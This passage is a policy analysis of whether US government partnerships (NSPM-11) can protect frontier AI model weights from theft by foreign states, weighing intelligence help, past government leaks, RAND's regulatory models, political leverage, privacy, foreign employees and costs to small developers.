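The main objection to government help is that developers already have a strong motive to protect what they sell. *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold, 2025) attributes this view to AI companies, their lobbyists and politicians who favour light regulation. There is some evidence for it. Anthropic and Google strengthened their security in 2025 when their tests suggested that new models were becoming more dangerous, and Anthropic has since turned away paying customers whom it suspected of distillation. But the leading developers don't appear to publish their security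 budgets, so outsiders can't tell whether spending has kept up with the value of the models.

Arnold replies that expecting a commercial company to defend itself against a determined state is "a recipe for failure". Companies also have the least commercial reason to guard against this kind of thief, because an intelligence service that secretly uses a stolen model for spying doesn't take the developer's customers, as a competitor might. The theft that does the country most harm could therefore cost the developer almost nothing.

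*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), by the consultancy Gladstone AI, reported "severe vulnerabilities" in how developers secure and manage their models. It followed 12 months of research and interviews with more than 100 specialists, including executives at leading AI companies and people who had run hacking campaigns for states. According to Arnold, the vulnerabilities included attacks that could paralyse a data centre for less than $20,000. Another attack worked out the architecture of a small model from the electricity its hardware used.

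If such a cheap attack can stop a data centre worth billions, security has been neglected. But Gladstone published a redacted version of its report, so outsiders can't check all the evidence. The findings are also more than a year old.

Developers' commercial motive only partly undercuts this premise. It probably gives them enough reason to defend themselves against competitors and criminals, but not to pay for protection against the best state hackers.

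### Skills that companies can't buy

This premise is the easiest to defend. No company can lawfully intercept a foreign spy agency's messages. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) expects developers to need the intelligence agencies' help at SL4 and SL5, the security levels meant to stop states. Nevo notes that the government has also developed tamper-resistant technology, some of which it has so far been reluctant to share. *Beyond Corporate Promises*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, points to tests that use classified data to judge a model's chemical and biological risks. A company couldn't run these tests alone because it isn't allowed to have the data.

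Some weaknesses also affect more than one company, so ARI, an advocacy group in Washington, wants the government to designate AI as critical infrastructure and protect the sector as a whole.

The government has failed to protect its own secrets, however, and three failures are especially relevant.

If the government vetted AI engineers as it vets applicants for security clearances, it would create files on the people whom foreign spies most want to recruit, and hackers could steal them. In 2015 the Office of Personnel Management, which then handled most federal background checks, disclosed that hackers had taken records on 21.5 million people. The records included forms in which clearance applicants had listed their relatives, debts and foreign contacts. American officials blamed China for the theft.

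The NSA, one of the agencies now offering to protect developers, has lost control of its own hacking tools. In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began to publish them. One tool exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows that the agency had kept secret. Microsoft fixed the flaw in March 2017, a month before the group published that tool, but many organisations hadn't installed the fix. In May the WannaCry attack, which the United States blamed on North Korea, used the tool to disable computers around the world, including many in British hospitals. The public still doesn't know how the tools got out of the NSA.

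The third loss came from inside the CIA. Joshua Schulte, a software engineer there, copied the agency's hacking tools in 2016 and gave them to WikiLeaks, which started publishing them in 2017. The CIA's own investigators estimated that he had taken between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. The higher figure equals 17 copies of a two-terabyte weights file. The investigators found that staff had shared administrators' passwords and that the agency hadn't properly controlled portable drives. They also concluded that the CIA might never have noticed the loss if a foreign state had received the tools and kept quiet.

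These cases show that clearances and guarded networks can fail against insiders as well as hackers. They don't show that the government is worse at keeping secrets than AI companies, because it holds far more secrets and faces more attacks, and developers' losses may be unknown.

The leaks show that information isn't safe just because the government has it. Its agencies may still have useful skills, since a warning about a foreign hacker is helpful even if the agency giving it has lost files of its own. But the leaks are a reason to share as little as possible with the agencies, and so to prefer a limited search of existing records to a full background check.

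### Whether voluntary partnership is enough

The best evidence on this premise comes from *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study of how other industries enforce security. It examined rules for nuclear plants, chemical sites, electricity companies, defence contractors, cloud providers, health records and payment cards. The study gives the number of sets of rules as seven but lists eight. The researchers also read earlier research and interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity between January and March 2025.

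They found that successful regimes need four things: an organisation with enough authority and staff, clear security requirements, a way to check compliance, and consequences for failing. They then designed three regimes for AI and compared them with voluntary cooperation:

| Model | Who takes part | Security | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards that the government enforces by law | Every developer of high-risk models | High | High | High |
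| Government approval before federal agencies can use a developer's models | Developers that want federal business | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification by an industry body | Developers that choose to join | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
| Self-regulation and voluntary cooperation with government | Developers that want help | Low | Low | Low |

NSPM-11's partnerships fit the model in the last row. Mitch and colleagues rate this model low on security because it would improve only particular areas, and only at companies that chose to work with the government. They still think it could be useful, and suggest shared intelligence, government hacking tests and access to vetting, much as NSPM-11 does.

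The ratings are predictions, since nobody has tried any of the three regimes on AI developers. Mitch and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't tell which existing regimes protect best, because little information about security results is public. They also spoke to relatively few current employees of AI companies, and some federal experts were reluctant to talk during the change of administration.

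Evidence from other industries is more persuasive than the ratings. American electricity companies had voluntary standards for decades, but some didn't fully comply. After a huge blackout in 2003, Congress made the standards enforceable. Health regulators at first relied mainly on organisations' self-assessments, and found widespread violations when they began their own audits.

The Defence Department had the same experience with its suppliers. It let them certify their own cybersecurity until auditors checked a sample in 2019 and found that some lacked basic protections such as multifactor login. Many contractors now need an independent assessment to win a contract. NSPM-11 models its help to AI developers on the support given to these companies.

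Supporters of a voluntary approach can reply that compulsory rules fail too. Government auditors found that officials hadn't updated the cybersecurity guidance for chemical sites in more than ten years. Congress then let the law behind the programme expire in 2023, so nobody can enforce it. The office that enforces the health rules had only 60 investigators at one point for more than a million organisations, or about one for every 17,000.

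This reply is weaker for AI because there are few companies to check. Belfield thinks regulators could concentrate on five to ten of the largest in the world. Sixty good inspectors could probably get to know all of them well.

A better reply for supporters is that the technology is progressing slowly. Developers can't comply with a law that requires chips that don't exist yet, and protection against the most capable states is still years away. Even RAND's strictest model doesn't require that protection. Mitch and colleagues say their enforced standards would defend against states, but the standards are generally meant to reach SL3 and SL4, which aren't designed to stop a leading state's top-priority operations.

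Their second model has the opposite problem. It would require security equivalent to SL5 before a federal agency could use an AI model on Secret or Top Secret data. If the government applied that rule today, it would probably have to remove every commercial AI model from its classified networks.

Nevo suggests developing the strongest protections now and deciding later whether to require them. Voluntary research partnerships suit the first stage, because companies can experiment without promising to adopt the results. But the government would then need a way to get the finished protections adopted, and companies may not volunteer if the protections would delay their progress by months.

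Critics of voluntary partnership differ on what should replace it. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) want the president to act. In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, published in Just Security, they argue that Washington must treat the security of leading AI companies as its own responsibility, "not a private business decision". NSPM-11 leaves that decision to "willing" companies. Under RAND's scheme, the White House could use purchasing rules to start the approval system for federal suppliers, but only Congress could impose standards on every developer of high-risk models.

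Arnold would divide models into three tiers. Low-risk models would stay unregulated, and developers of intermediate ones would have to publish safety information but keep the weights and new algorithms secret. The most dangerous models would require government-audited data centres and security clearances for staff. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a similar approach, in which government experts would publish a scale of hazards within six months and independent examiners would work inside the companies. It compares this to the Pentagon stationing its own staff in weapons factories.

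Neither plan is likely to become law soon. Trump's executive order of June 2026 says that none of its provisions authorises compulsory licensing, according to National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk*. The November elections gave Democrats at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Wiblin. Congress would need 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate to override a veto, so even if every Democrat voted for a bill, up to 40 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate would have to join them. Wiblin thinks a law that made companies stop weight theft before training more powerful models could get that much support, because nobody in Congress likes the idea of China having the weights.

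Experience in other industries shows that voluntary partnership is not enough, at least against foreign states. The partnerships are still useful, because a developer that accepts a warning or a test is safer than one that gets neither, and the government can offer both while Congress debates other measures.

### Leverage over companies

The government already has great power over AI companies. Rasser (2026) writes in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the US government caused two of America's most capable models to go offline worldwide for 18 days in June 2026. A few months earlier, the Defence Department had blacklisted Anthropic in a dispute over how the military could use its models.

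The partnerships could add to this power, although companies are subject to it even if they refuse security help. An agency that has tested a company's defences knows where they are weak, and officials could mention those weaknesses in an unrelated negotiation. A company that depends on the NSA's warnings may also hesitate to criticise the administration.

Vague rules make this worse. Under the June order, developers work with the government to choose which "trusted partners" get early access to the most capable models. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* says the order gives no criteria for choosing them. By October the administration had not published its AI framework. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, describes the framework as a licensing system in practice and says it was unclear which models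 it covered or even who could read it. If a company isn't allowed to see the rules, it can't easily tell whether a request is voluntary.

Leicht, in *Locked Down*, thinks the government is bound to take more control of advanced AI, because the dangers are real and states have always absorbed powerful technologies. He fears this will give control to intelligence agencies or "capricious political appointees", and wants security measures that distribute some of the power. At the extreme, a government might decide that a company is too important to remain privately owned, a possibility that The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* examines.

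Several safeguards would reduce the departments' leverage over developers without weakening the help. The departments could publish the standard terms of a partnership. They could also bar officials who see a company's test results from sharing them with officials who buy or regulate AI. An inspector general, an agency's internal watchdog, could check that they comply.

### Customers, employees and open research

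Developers hold enormous numbers of private conversations in which people discuss their health, work and politics. When a company reports a suspicious account to an intelligence agency, it may also send some of these conversations. The company must first remove unrelated personal details, but it has to decide which details are unrelated, perhaps during an attack. The customer will rarely find out what it sent. Warnings from the government to the company threaten privacy much less.

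Some campaigners want closer scrutiny of foreign employees. Amy Kremer, who chairs the advocacy group Humans First, said that foreign nationals at AI companies could expose sensitive information, according to Mint's *AI national security threat*. She pointed out that a spy can learn a lot without stealing a model, such as what a company is working on and with whom. The engineer accused of planting a recorder at OpenAI is a Saudi citizen, and Linwei Ding took Google's secrets while building a company in China.

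Nationality is still a poor test of loyalty. Schulte, who took the CIA's tools, was an American with a clearance. Suppose a developer employs 1,000 foreign engineers and three of them are spies. Excluding all 1,000 would also remove 997 innocent people, some of whom would take their knowledge to foreign competitors, and it would leave any American spies in place. Limiting what each engineer can copy works against spies of any nationality.

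Secrecy would also slow research. Arnold has written about the harm that excessive government secrecy does, but he would still classify the most dangerous models and the methods used to build them as state secrets. University researchers could then no longer read about those methods or test them. A strict secrecy law would also damage security, because outsiders like the researchers who extracted models' hidden reasoning in 2026 might be unable to look for such flaws or afraid to report them.

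NSPM-11's partnerships don't require this kind of secrecy, so the objection applies mainly to stricter schemes that might follow them. But the partnerships could still encourage secrecy, because an agency that helps protect a method has a reason to ask the company not to publish it, and a company that wants to keep the method from its competitors may be glad to agree.

### Small companies and the balance of costs

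Security rules usually favour large companies, which can spread the cost of a security team over far more revenue. Mitch and colleagues report that many small firms, especially start-ups with fewer than 50 employees, find the rules for defence contractors a serious barrier, and that some have given up military work.

Rules can exempt small developers. In RAND's strictest regulatory model, the heaviest duties would apply only to AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, which only rich companies can afford. Fines for the worst violations could start at $10 million, but the total might be capped at 2 per cent of a company's yearly revenue. These limits address the burden of regulation, but not the possibility that voluntary help may go to the companies that officials already know. If the NSA gives free tests and warnings to five leading developers, a sixth has to pay for its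 own tests and do without the secret warnings.

In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues set five conditions for any government action on advanced AI. It should target only activities that could do serious and irreversible harm, and slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible. It should be cheap or useful even if the feared dangers never appear. It shouldn't put more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage, or create an apparatus that someone is likely to misuse, for example to concentrate power in a few companies.

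These conditions were written for the risks of AI that automates AI research, but they also work well for government help with security. A warning about a planned break-in meets all five, provided that any developer in danger can get one. So does a government hacking test that the company can refuse, if the results go only to the people who need them to fix the flaws. Background checks are harder to justify, because they collect personal information and can end an innocent person's career. Excluding foreign staff or classifying whole fields of research fails at least two of the conditions, since either would be expensive even if no one tried to spy and would give officials a power they could easily abuse.

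Some forms of government help are therefore not worth their drawbacks. Warnings and tests still are, provided that their terms are published and smaller developers have equal access to them.
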